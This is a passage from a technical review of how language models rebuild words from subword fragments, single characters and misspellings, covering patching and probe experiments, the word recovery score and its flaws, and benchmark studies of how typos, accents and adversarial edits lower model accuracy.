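- ALiBi, used in BLOOM, lowers the attention score in proportion to distance.

The table gives the first layer at which patching the last position closed at least 80% of the gap.

| Encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
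|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

GPT-J and GPT-Neo have the same training data, tokenizer and activation function, but GPT-J uses rotary position encoding and GPT-Neo uses learned positions. For words split into two pieces, patching after layer 1 closed 82.8% of the gap in GPT-J and 4.0% in GPT-Neo. GPT-J is also more than four times as large, but size did not separate the two groups across the twelve models.

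One proposed explanation is that a head with rotary encoding can select the previous token directly, while a model with learned positions first has to compute which token that is. Nobody has tested this yet. Kamoda and colleagues' results complicate it a little, since GPT-2's first layer already favours nearby tokens, but that general preference is less precise than selecting the token immediately before.

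Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, found differences even among newer models. They took 3,432 English words that could be either one token or two and gave six models the whole words and the fragments separately. They then added the two fragment vectors and looked for a single rotation (or reflection) W that would map the sums X onto the whole-word vectors Y:

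W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖.

They fitted W on 2,745 words and tested on the other 687 whether the nearest whole-word vector was the right one. This worked well through most layers of Gemma-2 and Aya. In Falcon and Qwen2.5 it worked in early layers but less well later. In two Llama 3 models it worked only moderately, and only before the first layer.

When the model received both fragments together, the sums matched well in Llama's middle layers too. Llama therefore seems to rely more on interaction between the fragments, which fits the role of attention in the patching experiments. The base versions of the models showed the same three patterns as the instruction-tuned ones, which is further evidence that models learn to combine fragments during pretraining. A good match shows that the whole-word vectors are arranged in much the same way as the sums, but not that the model adds the fragments.

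### Predicting failure from early layers

If detokenization is largely complete by layer 2 for two-piece words, the hidden state there should reveal whether it has worked. The 2026 experiments tested this with a simple probe. They took the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and calculated the average hidden state of each group at the last fragment. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

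**d** = (**μ**_successful − **μ**_failed) / |**μ**_successful − **μ**_failed|.

The score of a new split word is **h** · **d**, where **h** is its hidden state at the same layer. A higher score predicts success.

In Llama-2-7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. With randomly shuffled labels, it did no better than chance. A probe built from isolated words reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

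These figures probably overstate how well the probe would work in practice, because the test left out the middle 60% of words, which are the hardest to classify. Still, the probe detects information that surface features, such as those Wolf and colleagues tested, largely miss. A program could use such a probe to flag a badly read word before the model writes an answer.

### Words that never had a single token

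Canonicity compares the model with itself rather than with an outside standard of meaning, so it would count a split word as a partial failure if its hidden state were unusual, even if later layers still interpreted it correctly. Canonicity is strongly but imperfectly related to next-token predictions. Even in the top fifth by canonicity, 22% of split words led to a different most likely token.

The method also works only for words that have a single token. Rare words, technical terms and many names don't, so there is no whole-word hidden state to compare them with. Detokenization matters most for these words in ordinary use, and the patching experiments can't show whether the model rebuilds them in the same way.

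Some evidence suggests that the process is at least similar. *Defragmenting Language Models* applied the repeat-the-word method to naturally split words and found that models often build them up from the beginning. "Layla", for example, is split into L+ay+la. The hidden state at "ay" yields "Lay" in the first layer, and the one at "la" yields "Layla" in the fifth. The same gradual merging appeared in several languages, including Gujarati. It resembles the way information passes from fragment to fragment in Llama-2-7B, although the method shows only what the hidden states contain, not which components put it there.

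## How a model reads text one character at a time

Character-level tokenization turns "natural" into seven tokens instead of one. To answer a question about natural gas, a model could reason over the letters directly, or it could first rebuild the usual tokens and process them much like ordinary text. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (March 2026), Yang and colleagues argue that models rebuild the tokens. They could read many of the usual tokens from the hidden states of models that had received only letters, and accuracy fell when they interfered with the early layers. However, the share of tokens they could read does not predict how well a model copes. The share was similar in two of their three models, but one lost 6 points of accuracy on average and the other lost 33.

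### The word recovery score

The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, with no further training. All four question sets are multiple choice: the two parts of ARC, OpenbookQA, and CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday knowledge.

The word recovery score is the share of a text's canonical tokens that researchers can read from the hidden states when the input is single characters. Yang and colleagues calculate it separately for each layer ℓ:

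1. The model receives the text as single characters, and the program stores the hidden state **h**_*j* at each character *j*.
2. The program converts each hidden state into probabilities for the whole vocabulary, as if layer ℓ were the last one: *p*_*j* = softmax(W_out **h**_*j*). W_out contains one vector per token, the token's output embedding. This is the ordinary logit lens.
3. It keeps the five most probable tokens at each position and pools them into one set, P_ℓ.
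4. It compares this set with T, the set of distinct canonical tokens in the text.

The score is

R_ℓ = |T ∩ P_ℓ| / |T|.

For example, "What is natural gas?" has 20 characters and normally becomes five tokens: "What", "is", "natural", "gas" and the question mark. Five read-outs at each of 20 positions give at most 100 different candidates. If "What", "natural" and "gas" are among them and the other two tokens are not, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. A repeated token counts once.

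This test is more lenient than the one Kaplan and colleagues used for words in two to five pieces. They checked only the last piece and accepted only the best match. Yang and colleagues also tried keeping between 1 and 20 tokens per position. Keeping more raised the scores, but the pattern across layers stayed the same.

### Scores in the three models

The table gives the highest score in any layer, as a percentage, and the change in accuracy from canonical to character-level input.

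| Question set | Gemma: recovery | Gemma: accuracy | Qwen: recovery | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: recovery | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 96.8 | 96.8 → 93.3 | 75.0 | 95.6 → 93.3 | 72.2 | 88.6 → 52.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 90.6 → 86.6 | 75.5 | 91.6 → 87.6 | 73.6 | 76.6 → 42.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 96.4 | 80.7 → 74.8 | 59.4 | 85.3 → 76.2 | 57.7 | 73.9 → 40.5 |
| OpenbookQA | 95.7 | 87.8 → 80.0 | 61.8 | 86.6 → 78.4 | 60.5 | 77.0 → 46.2 |

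In Gemma, most tokens became readable in the early layers and stayed that way. In Qwen and Llama, only about a quarter became readable early on, and the score then rose sharply in the middle to late layers. Within each model, the curves for the four question sets had nearly the same shape.

Pooling the read-outs from the whole text could inflate these scores. For example, "gas" might appear at the end of "natural" because the model has predicted the next word. Answer options also tend to repeat words from the question, so a token can appear in several places.

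An appendix therefore reports a stricter version, which counts a token only if it appears in the read-outs at its own letters:

R_group = (number of tokens in T that appear at their own letters) / |T|.

The scores were slightly lower, but the differences between models and layers remained, so guesses about upcoming words or chance matches elsewhere are unlikely to explain the main result.

The stricter version still counts single-character tokens, such as the question mark, which the model doesn't have to assemble. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens often shows the input token in more than half the layers of BLOOM and of a small OPT model. If it does the same in these three models, some punctuation marks and one-letter words count as recovered only because the lens is showing the input.

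### Removing a word's direction

A model might contain a readable copy of a word without using it. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed the word from the hidden states and measured whether accuracy fell. For a canonical token *t* with output embedding **w**_*t*, they changed the hidden state at each of its letters:

**h**_*j* ← **h**_*j* − ⟨**h**_*j*, **w**_*t*⟩ **w**_*t*.

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how far the hidden state points in the token's direction. At the letters of "natural", for example, the operation is meant to remove the part of the hidden state that points towards "natural" and leave the rest. It was applied in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last, while the model generated its answer.

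Accuracy dropped substantially in all three models when the removal started in the early layers. The drop shrank quickly as the starting layer moved later, until the removal made little difference. In Qwen and Llama, starting in the early layers greatly reduced accuracy even though only about a quarter of the tokens were readable there. Starting after the late rise in recovery barely reduced it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the words recovered early are necessary for understanding the text and that those recovered later are largely redundant.

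The formula removes a direction exactly only if **w**_*t* has length 1. Let *a* be the component of **h**_*j* in the token's direction and *r* the length of **w**_*t*. The operation subtracts *ar*², which leaves

*a*(1 − *r*²).

The operation removes the whole component when *r* = 1 but leaves three quarters of it when *r* = 0.5. When *r* = 2, the result is −3*a*, so the component is three times as large and points the opposite way. Applying the operation in three layers would turn *a* into −27*a* if the layers themselves added nothing. Dividing the subtracted term by *r*² makes the formula correct for any length.

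Yang and colleagues do not say whether they scaled the vectors to unit length, although their code may do so. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the same formula and specifies a unit vector. The missing detail matters because an error that grows with each repetition would do the most damage when the removal starts early, which matches the results.

### Missing controls

Removing anything from a hidden state can harm a model, so experiments of this kind need a comparison. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) compared its results with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) used a common method to remove information about grammatical relations from the language model BERT, and its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. But removing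 equally many random directions lowered accuracy to 4.7%, so the first result is little evidence that BERT relies on grammatical information to predict words.

That method removed 779 directions. A more precise method removed 41 and lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions lowered it only to 94.0%. Yang and colleagues report no random control, but they removed just one direction at each letter. If they scaled that direction correctly, removing it would probably have a larger effect than removing a random one.

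A harder test would be to remove the direction of a different word, for example removing the direction of "gas" from the letters of "natural". This matters because when the vectors of different tokens overlap, as they can, removing one also removes part of many others. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) measured the overlap between the input embeddings in many models. The table gives the cosine similarity two standard deviations above the average for all pairs of tokens, a rough upper limit for unrelated tokens.

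| Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.08 |

Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B use the same vectors for input and output, so the overlap applies directly to the vectors that Yang and colleagues removed. In these two models, some of the damage may come from losing a component that many tokens share. Qwen2.5-7B has separate output embeddings, and their overlap may differ.

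The conclusion about late layers has another problem. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, then removed the direction that a probe used to read the answer and trained a new probe on what was left. In one model, the old probe had been 98.7% accurate and the new one was 98.8% accurate, so the same information was also present in other directions.

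A model might likewise still represent a word after the word's output direction is removed, so the harmless removals in late layers don't show that the model has finished using the word. When Jiang removed every direction that a linear probe could use, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when the same number of random directions were removed. Removing a single direction had made some of the same representations look unimportant. The drop in accuracy from early removal is less open to this objection because it suggests that later layers use the removed direction, provided that the scaling was right and the damage was specific to the word.

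### Blocking attention among a word's letters

If a model rebuilds words, attention has to bring their letters together. Yang and colleagues therefore blocked attention among the letters that make up one canonical token. For letters *j* and *k* of the same token, they set the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax:

A_*jk* ← −∞.

The softmax turns this into a weight of zero, so the position of "s" in "gas" can no longer draw on "g" or "a". It can still draw on the letters of earlier words.

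Blocking this attention from an early layer onwards lowered accuracy substantially, while blocking it only in later layers had a much smaller effect. When Yang and colleagues blocked it in the first five layers alone and measured recovery in all layers, the word recovery score fell in every model and on every question set. This is the most direct evidence in the study that early attention among letters helps produce the words that the read-out finds. It also fits the experiments with words split into two pieces, where attention brings in the earlier fragment before the MLP combines the two.

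The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model reasons over letters or words. A model that reasoned over letters directly would also have to combine them, if only to distinguish "gas" from "sag", so both accounts predict that the model will do badly when the letters of a word can't interact.

The mask may also block more than its description suggests. A letter can normally attend to itself and to earlier letters, which makes six connections within "gas": one for "g", two for "a" and three for "s". The formula includes the case *j* = *k*, so taken literally it also blocks the three connections from a letter to itself, and each letter loses access to its own position as well as to the earlier letters in the word.

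Blocking an equal number of connections between nearby letters of different words would show whether connections within a word are special. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) reports a comparable control with whole-word pairs in Llama-2-7B. The result makes it more plausible that attention within a word has a special role, but the study used a different model and split words much less severely.

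In both of Yang and colleagues' accuracy tests, the interference runs from a starting layer through the last one, so an earlier start disturbs more layers. Accuracy would therefore fall further with an earlier start even if disturbing each layer did equal harm. The results do show that interfering with only the late layers does fairly little harm. Measuring what each group of early layers contributes would require interfering with a few layers at a time and recording accuracy. Yang and colleagues interfered with just the first five layers in one test, but they report only the recovery score for it.

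### Similar recovery, very different losses

Averaged over the four question sets, models that recover more words do not consistently lose less accuracy. They should if rebuilding words is what makes a model robust.

| Model | Highest recovery | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.4 | 5.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 5.9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0 | 33.5 points |

Qwen and Llama differed by two points in token recovery, but Llama lost more than five times as much accuracy. Gemma recovered far more tokens than Qwen but did hardly any better. Correcting for lucky guesses widens the gap between Qwen and Llama. Depending on the question set, Qwen kept 86% to 97% of its margin above chance, while Llama kept 34% to 44%.

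The word recovery score does not predict robustness across these model families. Within a single model it is a somewhat better guide, but still unreliable. Gemma and Qwen both had higher recovery on the two ARC sets than on the other two, and lost less accuracy there. Llama also had higher recovery on the ARC sets, but its accuracy losses there were no smaller.

### What the score may miss

The mismatch doesn't refute the idea that models rebuild words, because the read-out may suit some models better than others. Yang and colleagues compare hidden states with output embeddings, whereas Kaplan and colleagues compared them with input embeddings to find split words. Guha found that in models with separate embeddings, a token's input and output vectors are largely at right angles. A hidden state can then closely resemble one but not the other, so the score may miss some of the words Qwen rebuilds.

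Early layers are particularly hard to read. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the logit lens often fails to decode them and that its top-ranked tokens there are hard to trust. The tuned lens reduces the problem by training a separate conversion for each layer before the read-out. Later layers can also be hard to read. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in the final layer of a Qwen model, the direct read-out scored 0.002 on geography questions, while a tuned lens scored 0.576. The late rise in Qwen's recovery may therefore show when the logit lens can first decode the words, some time after the model has rebuilt them.

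This explanation works less well for Llama-3.2-3B, which has the same late rise although its input and output embeddings are identical. But a model can also use information about a word before its hidden state resembles the word. Busigin and Pinter found that in Llama-2-7B, the three most important attention heads in layer 1 add a signal that points only very slightly towards the whole word's embedding (average cosine similarity 0.053). Later components use this signal to rebuild the word, but a read-out that tests for the finished word would miss it at that stage.

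The score also doesn't reflect which tokens the model recovers. A model that recovers "What", "natural" and "gas" gets 0.6, and so does one that recovers "What", "is" and the question mark, though only the first has the words it needs to answer. Because the score is the highest from any layer, it also doesn't show how early the model recovers the words. When a word appears near the end of the network, the model has few layers left in which to use it.

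Some of Llama's loss may come from its size rather than from trouble rebuilding words. It is the smallest of the three models, with less than half as many parameters as Qwen, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model family from that of size. A smaller model may struggle more to track a much longer input, or to follow the instruction to choose an option when that instruction is also split into single characters.

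### How much early assembly explains

The interventions reasonably support a modest version of the claim, that models combine the letters of a word in their early layers and that their accuracy on character-level text depends on this. Gemma and Qwen kept most of their accuracy on such text, but it is still unknown how much of that came from rebuilding words, because the damage from an intervention doesn't measure this, particularly without controls.

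A model that rebuilds words can still work with individual letters. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B counted letters more accurately with character-level input, so the letters must remain useful for some tasks. All four question sets in the recovery study test knowledge and reasoning, where whole words matter most. A model might use rebuilt words for those questions and individual letters for spelling.

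Wolf and colleagues cited the study in November 2026 as the explanation of how models read text letter by letter, but did not repeat its tests. Activation patching could show where Llama loses accuracy on character-level text. Researchers would copy the hidden state of each whole word from a run with canonical tokenization to the word's last letter in the character-level run. If this restored most of the lost accuracy, Llama's difficulty would be in rebuilding words from letters; otherwise, it would be at a later step.

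## How much spelling errors cost

In most tests from 2025 and 2026, language models lose between 1% and 11% of their accuracy when about one word in ten has a typo. Errors chosen to mislead the model reduce accuracy several times as much as the same number of random errors. Unlike retokenization, a typo changes the characters as well as the tokens, so these losses reflect both changes.

### Keyboard slips in twelve languages

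Most earlier tests used English and ignored how people type. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a generator that imitates slips on a physical keyboard. The experimenter sets a typo rate, such as one typo per ten words, and the program repeats three steps until it has made enough errors:

1. It picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. A nine-letter word is therefore 1.5 times as likely as a four-letter one. It skips one-letter words and numbers, whether in digits or in words.
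2. It picks a position in the word. It never picks the first letter, and it picks the last letter twice as often as the second.
3. It picks one of four errors. Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a 28.25% chance, and insertion has 15.25%. A replacement uses the key directly to the left or right. A transposition swaps two neighbouring letters only if different hands type them, as with u and g in "hgus".

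Raters judged 10 of 15 English sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with errors generated without regard to the keyboard. The generator also scored higher in every other language except Arabic.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families on Belebele, MGSM, a multilingual MMLU, translation to and from English, and XNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept the instructions free of typos. The table shows how much of their average score the instruction-tuned models lost at one typo per ten words.

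| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models lost less in two of the three families. The table may understate the losses of the smallest models, because a score near chance has little room to fall. Instruction-tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions, but they started from higher scores.

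Solved examples in the prompt did not make the models more robust to typos. Adding three examples raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen, but the gap between scores on clean and misspelled questions hardly changed. The examples contained typos at the same rate as the questions, so the experiment does not show whether clean examples would help.

### Which tasks and languages suffer most

Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos harm reasoning most and XNLI least. At four typos per ten words, the instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% on the MGSM math problems. But XNLI has three options, so guessing gives a score of about 33%, whereas guessing rarely solves a math problem. The next table shows Gemma-3-4B's scores, averaged over up to four languages, after the correction for guessing.

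| Test | 1 typo per 10 words | 7 typos per 10 words | Share of score kept | Share of margin above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 53.8% | 38.8% | 72% | 72% |
| Belebele | 76.6% | 61.9% | 81% | 71% |
| XNLI | 55.8% | 43.2% | 77% | 44% |
| MMLU, multilingual | 43.4% | 31.3% | 72% | 34% |

After the correction, spelling errors hurt the model's math less than its judgments on XNLI. The order also depends on the kind of error, and reverses for errors made without regard to keyboard layout. With those errors, the model kept only 26% of its score on MGSM, the math benchmark, and 32% of its margin on XNLI.

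The loss also varied by language. At one typo per ten words, Gemma lost 1.5% of its score in German and 2.8% in French, but 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data and to familiarity with the Latin script. Qwen's results fit this explanation less well, since it lost more in English (5.6%) than in Russian (4.7%). Some of the differences come from the mix of tasks, because not every test exists in every language. Greek, for example, has no math problems. Typos harmed translation from English less than translation into English.

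### Typing Japanese

Most people type Japanese by spelling out its sound in Roman letters. A program called an input-method editor (IME) turns the letters into kana, which stand for syllables, and then offers kanji words with that sound. The input "sanka", for example, can become 参加 (participation) or 酸化 (oxidation).

A user can therefore make two kinds of error. They can choose the wrong candidate, which gives a correctly written word with the wrong meaning. They can also misplace a letter while typing, before the conversion, which can garble the whole word. For example, "sanak" becomes 三亜k, which means nothing.

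In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) compared how these errors affect eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. They used 384 multiple-choice questions from three Japanese benchmarks and altered about 10% of the eligible words or characters in each question. The five solved examples in the prompt had no errors.

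| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two letters swapped before conversion | 56.2% |
| One letter replaced before conversion | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Letters and digits in their wide Japanese form | 61.0% |

Typing errors caused nearly all of the drop in scores. On questions about everyday knowledge, swapped letters lowered the average score from 84.7% to 73.8%, and replaced letters lowered it to 73.0%. Models that reason in writing before they answer also scored lower. Replaced letters reduced GPT-OSS-20B's score over all questions from 70.8% to 61.5%.

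Choosing the wrong conversion in a Japanese input method editor (IME) lowered the score by only 0.4 points. In one question, 現在 (currently) became 原罪 (original sin), which is also pronounced "genzai", and the model still answered correctly. The rest of the question probably made the intended meaning clear.

The small average loss may understate the harm from such errors, because the program replaced only words on a prepared list of homophones, and questions without any of these words could not change. The last two rows have the same problem, since their methods alter only questions that contain Roman letters or digits. A fairer comparison would count only the questions that each method altered. The finger slips are also not very realistic, because the program swapped a consonant for any other consonant rather than for one on a neighbouring key.

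### Random, realistic and worst-case errors

Let *c*ᵢ(*e*) be 1 if a model answers question *i* correctly after the edit *e*, and 0 if it does not. Tests with random or realistic errors estimate an average over *N* questions:

A_average = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₑ *q*(*e*) *c*ᵢ(*e*),

where *q*(*e*) is the probability of each edit. A random test spreads this probability evenly, while a realistic one gives more of it to common slips. A worst-case test counts a question as correct only if the model survives every permitted edit:

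A_worst = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minₑ *c*ᵢ(*e*).

Random typos can lower accuracy far less than typos chosen by an attacker. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, but 2% of the possible edits to each question would make the model answer wrongly. One random typo in each question then lowers accuracy to 98%, while an attacker who can find the harmful edits lowers it to zero.

Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with random errors in *Tokenization Falling Short*. They divided questions from four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, into windows of two, three or five characters, and gave each window a 30% chance of an insertion, deletion or replacement. Every model they tested, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4 Turbo, lost accuracy. These errors did more harm than shuffling letters within words.

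Scores tended to hold steady or rise as the windows grew. Chai and colleagues attribute this to longer stretches of text being more coherent. A simpler explanation is that larger windows produce fewer errors. If each window receives at most one edit, two-character windows give 15 errors per 100 characters, or almost one per word, and five-character windows give 6. Both rates are far higher than in most people's typing.

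Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, searched for harmful typos instead:

1. The program uses the model's gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output, to find the most influential words.
2. It makes a batch of candidates, each with one random typo in one of these words.
3. It keeps the candidate that most raises the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question."
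4. It repeats the process for each further edit.

These are the results on GSM8K.

| Model | No errors | Four random edits | Four chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% | 39.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9% | 40.3% | 29.8% |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2% | 37.4% | 26.4% |

Four edits to a 37-word problem about beef jerky are about one per nine words, close to the lowest rate in Zhao and colleagues' tests. At that rate, random errors appear not to reduce Gemma-7B's accuracy, but deliberately chosen ones reduce it by a quarter. A single chosen edit lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy to 38.6%, slightly below its accuracy with four random edits.

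Even these figures are only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because the search tries a small sample of edits and looks for ones that encourage a refusal, not a wrong answer. Gan and colleagues also report that GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 88% to 81% with eight edits, but they had chosen those edits to mislead Mistral-7B. The result shows that few of Mistral's weaknesses carried over to GPT-4, but not how GPT-4 would do against edits chosen to mislead it.

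Random and realistic errors can also give very different results. Zhao and colleagues compared three sources of errors on MGSM with Gemma-3-4B.

| Source of errors | 1 per 10 words | 4 per 10 words | 7 per 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring the keyboard | 46.9% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| Corrections in Wikipedia's edit history | 53.3% | 36.2% | 16.4% |
| Simulated keyboard slips | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |

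At the highest typo rate, the model solves more than three times as many problems with simulated slips as with random errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models tolerate realistic typos better because their training data contained similar ones. Zhao and colleagues' own typos did the least damage in 12 of the 15 combinations of test and typo rate, although they describe that damage as generally falling between that of the other two sources.

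The simulation may therefore understate the harm from real mistakes. However, the Wikipedia edits also include words replaced by others with a different meaning, which are not typos. Changes to numbers may also matter, because a changed quantity changes the answer to a math problem. The keyboard generator does not change numbers, but the description of the other two methods mentions no such protection.

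### A dropped accent that changes the answer

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, made two altered versions of 4,200 French questions from seven tasks. The second version keeps all the errors of the first and adds at least one more, so a change in the answer between the two must come from the added errors. One question asks for 30,000 divided by 10 and then by 10 again:

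1. With the original text, Qwen3-14B chooses the correct answer, 300.
2. In the first altered version, *résultant* (resulting) and one of two occurrences of *divisé* (divided) lose their accents. The model still chooses 300, although with a different probability.
3. In the second version, the other *divisé* also becomes *divise*. The model now chooses a wrong answer.

The changed tokens are the more likely cause, because the tokenizer returns different IDs for *divise* than for the correct spelling, and possibly a different number of them. The misspelling probably did not obscure the meaning, since *divise* is easy to recognise, the same spelling had already appeared once without changing the answer, and the numbers stayed the same.

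The characters and the tokens changed together in this example, so it can't show which change caused the error. Splitting *divisé* into different tokens while keeping its accent would show whether the change in tokens is enough to cause the error on its own.

Other errors change a word's meaning, as when one of Gan and colleagues' edits turned the answer option "Time-bound" into "Tie-bound". But the edit their search selected most often was an extra space. A doubled space between words leaves every word intact, so any harm it does must come from the unfamiliar tokens.

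A small edit is most likely to make a correct answer wrong when the model gives two options similar probabilities. Yu and colleagues sorted the questions each model had answered correctly by the gap in probability between its two most probable options. In all six models, the quarter of questions with the smallest gap had the highest share of answers that became wrong. The dropped accent may therefore have changed which of two close options ranked first without making the question much harder to understand.

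### Results for newer models

Yu and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing a letter with a neighbouring one on a French keyboard in about 10% of words lowered their accuracy by between 0.89 and 4.02 points. Missing accents and apostrophes lowered it less, although only about 5% of words lost an apostrophe. Over all three kinds of error, larger models in each family lost less accuracy.

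Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, report much larger losses from fewer errors. They put one typo in each of 5% of the words in MMLU questions and averaged the results over five random placements.

| Model | No errors | Typos in 5% of words | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | 15.7 |

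GPT-5-thinking-nano is a small reasoning model. Its written reasoning usually showed that it had detected the typo, but its share of wrong answers still rose from 8.7% to 13.5%.

These losses are hard to reconcile with the French results. Oddly, GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when 5% of words had typos, but only another 6.1 when the share rose to 75%. If unreadable words caused most of the harm, most of the loss should have come with the increase to 75%.

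The models may have memorized some questions, so that even a single edit made the wording less familiar. Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions seen in training, and the losses were similar but somewhat smaller. Memorization can therefore explain only part of the effect.

The link between size and robustness is also less regular than the French results suggest. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that typos lowered the score of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, by 9.79% on MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, while Llama-3.2-1B improved slightly. But the smaller model may have been answering mostly at random. None of these studies tested the largest models of late 2026, and results for smaller models are a poor guide to how much typos would lower the largest models' scores.

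### Typos in requests to an assistant

Automated assistants often begin by sorting a request into a category, such as setting an alarm or playing music, so a misspelled word can trigger the wrong action. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 models on 500 such requests and measures the effect of typos separately from that of three other changes. The main comparison uses the 28 models that sorted more than 30% of the clean requests correctly.

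- Typos (random substitutions, insertions and deletions of characters) did the most harm, and the amount varied most between models.
- Swapping neighbouring words cost 2.2 points on average.
- Removing punctuation made almost no difference.
- Writing everything in lowercase had no measurable effect.

High accuracy on clean requests did not guarantee robustness to typos. Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its score by nearly nine times as many points as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. The exact ratio is unreliable because the test used a single random set of typos and each score has a standard error of about two points.

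Transcribed speech contains a different mix of errors. Suresh and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed. The model gave the exact answer to 49.5% of the questions, compared with 60.0% when it had the original text. The transcripts contained misspellings, split words, wrong words and faulty grammar, so spelling explains only part of the difference, and how much is unknown.

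## How a model repairs a misspelled word

Unlike the fragments of a split word, the fragments of a misspelled word don't spell the intended word, so the model has to infer it from similar spelling, the surrounding text or both. In Llama-2-7B, the intended word is readable in the hidden states about half as often after a typo as after a split. Some neurons respond strongly to typos, but switching them off lowers accuracy on correctly spelled text almost as much as on misspelled text.

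### Half as many words recovered

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their read-out experiment with typos. They took words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as one token, changed each in one of three ways and let the tokenizer split the result. These are their examples for "development".

| Change | Misspelling | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | develpoment | de + vel + p + oment |
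| One letter deleted | develoment | de + vel + oment |
| One letter inserted | develfopment | dev + elf + op + ment |

For misspelled words, as for split words, the read-out found the correctly spelled word most often around layer 15. It succeeded there in only about 40% of cases, compared with more than 80% for split words. Counting success in any layer, it found 66% of misspelled words and 93.2% of split words. The MLP outputs matched the intended word slightly more often than the hidden states did, in about 70% of cases, and did so a few layers earlier.

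The wrong letters may not explain the whole gap between the split words and the misspelled ones. The split words were cut at random, while the tokenizer determined the cuts in the misspelled words, and a model can handle one split of a word much better than another.

The share of words recovered also depends heavily on the read-out. In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models sentences that ended in a common misspelling and checked whether the intended word was among the ten best matches at the misspelling's last fragment. The table shows how often it was, averaged over layers, for three read-outs and five of the models.

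| Model | Input embeddings | Logit lens | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 89.2% | 11.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 13.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7% | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4% | 16.7% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.1% | 11.2% | 20.8% |

Comparison with input embeddings, which is close to Kaplan and colleagues' method, works very well for OLMo 3 but almost never for Gemma 3. The 40% that Kaplan and colleagues report is therefore specific to one model and one method, and is not an estimate of how many misspelled words models understand.

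The third method, iLens, runs a hidden state through the model's remaining layers but lets it attend only to itself, so any word that appears at the end must come from information already in that state. In these five models, the intended word first appeared, on average, between 21% and 30% of the way through the layers. This average counts a word that never appears as 100%, so at least 70% of the words must have appeared at some layer in each model. So by a third of the way through the network, the last fragment's position often holds enough information to identify the intended word.

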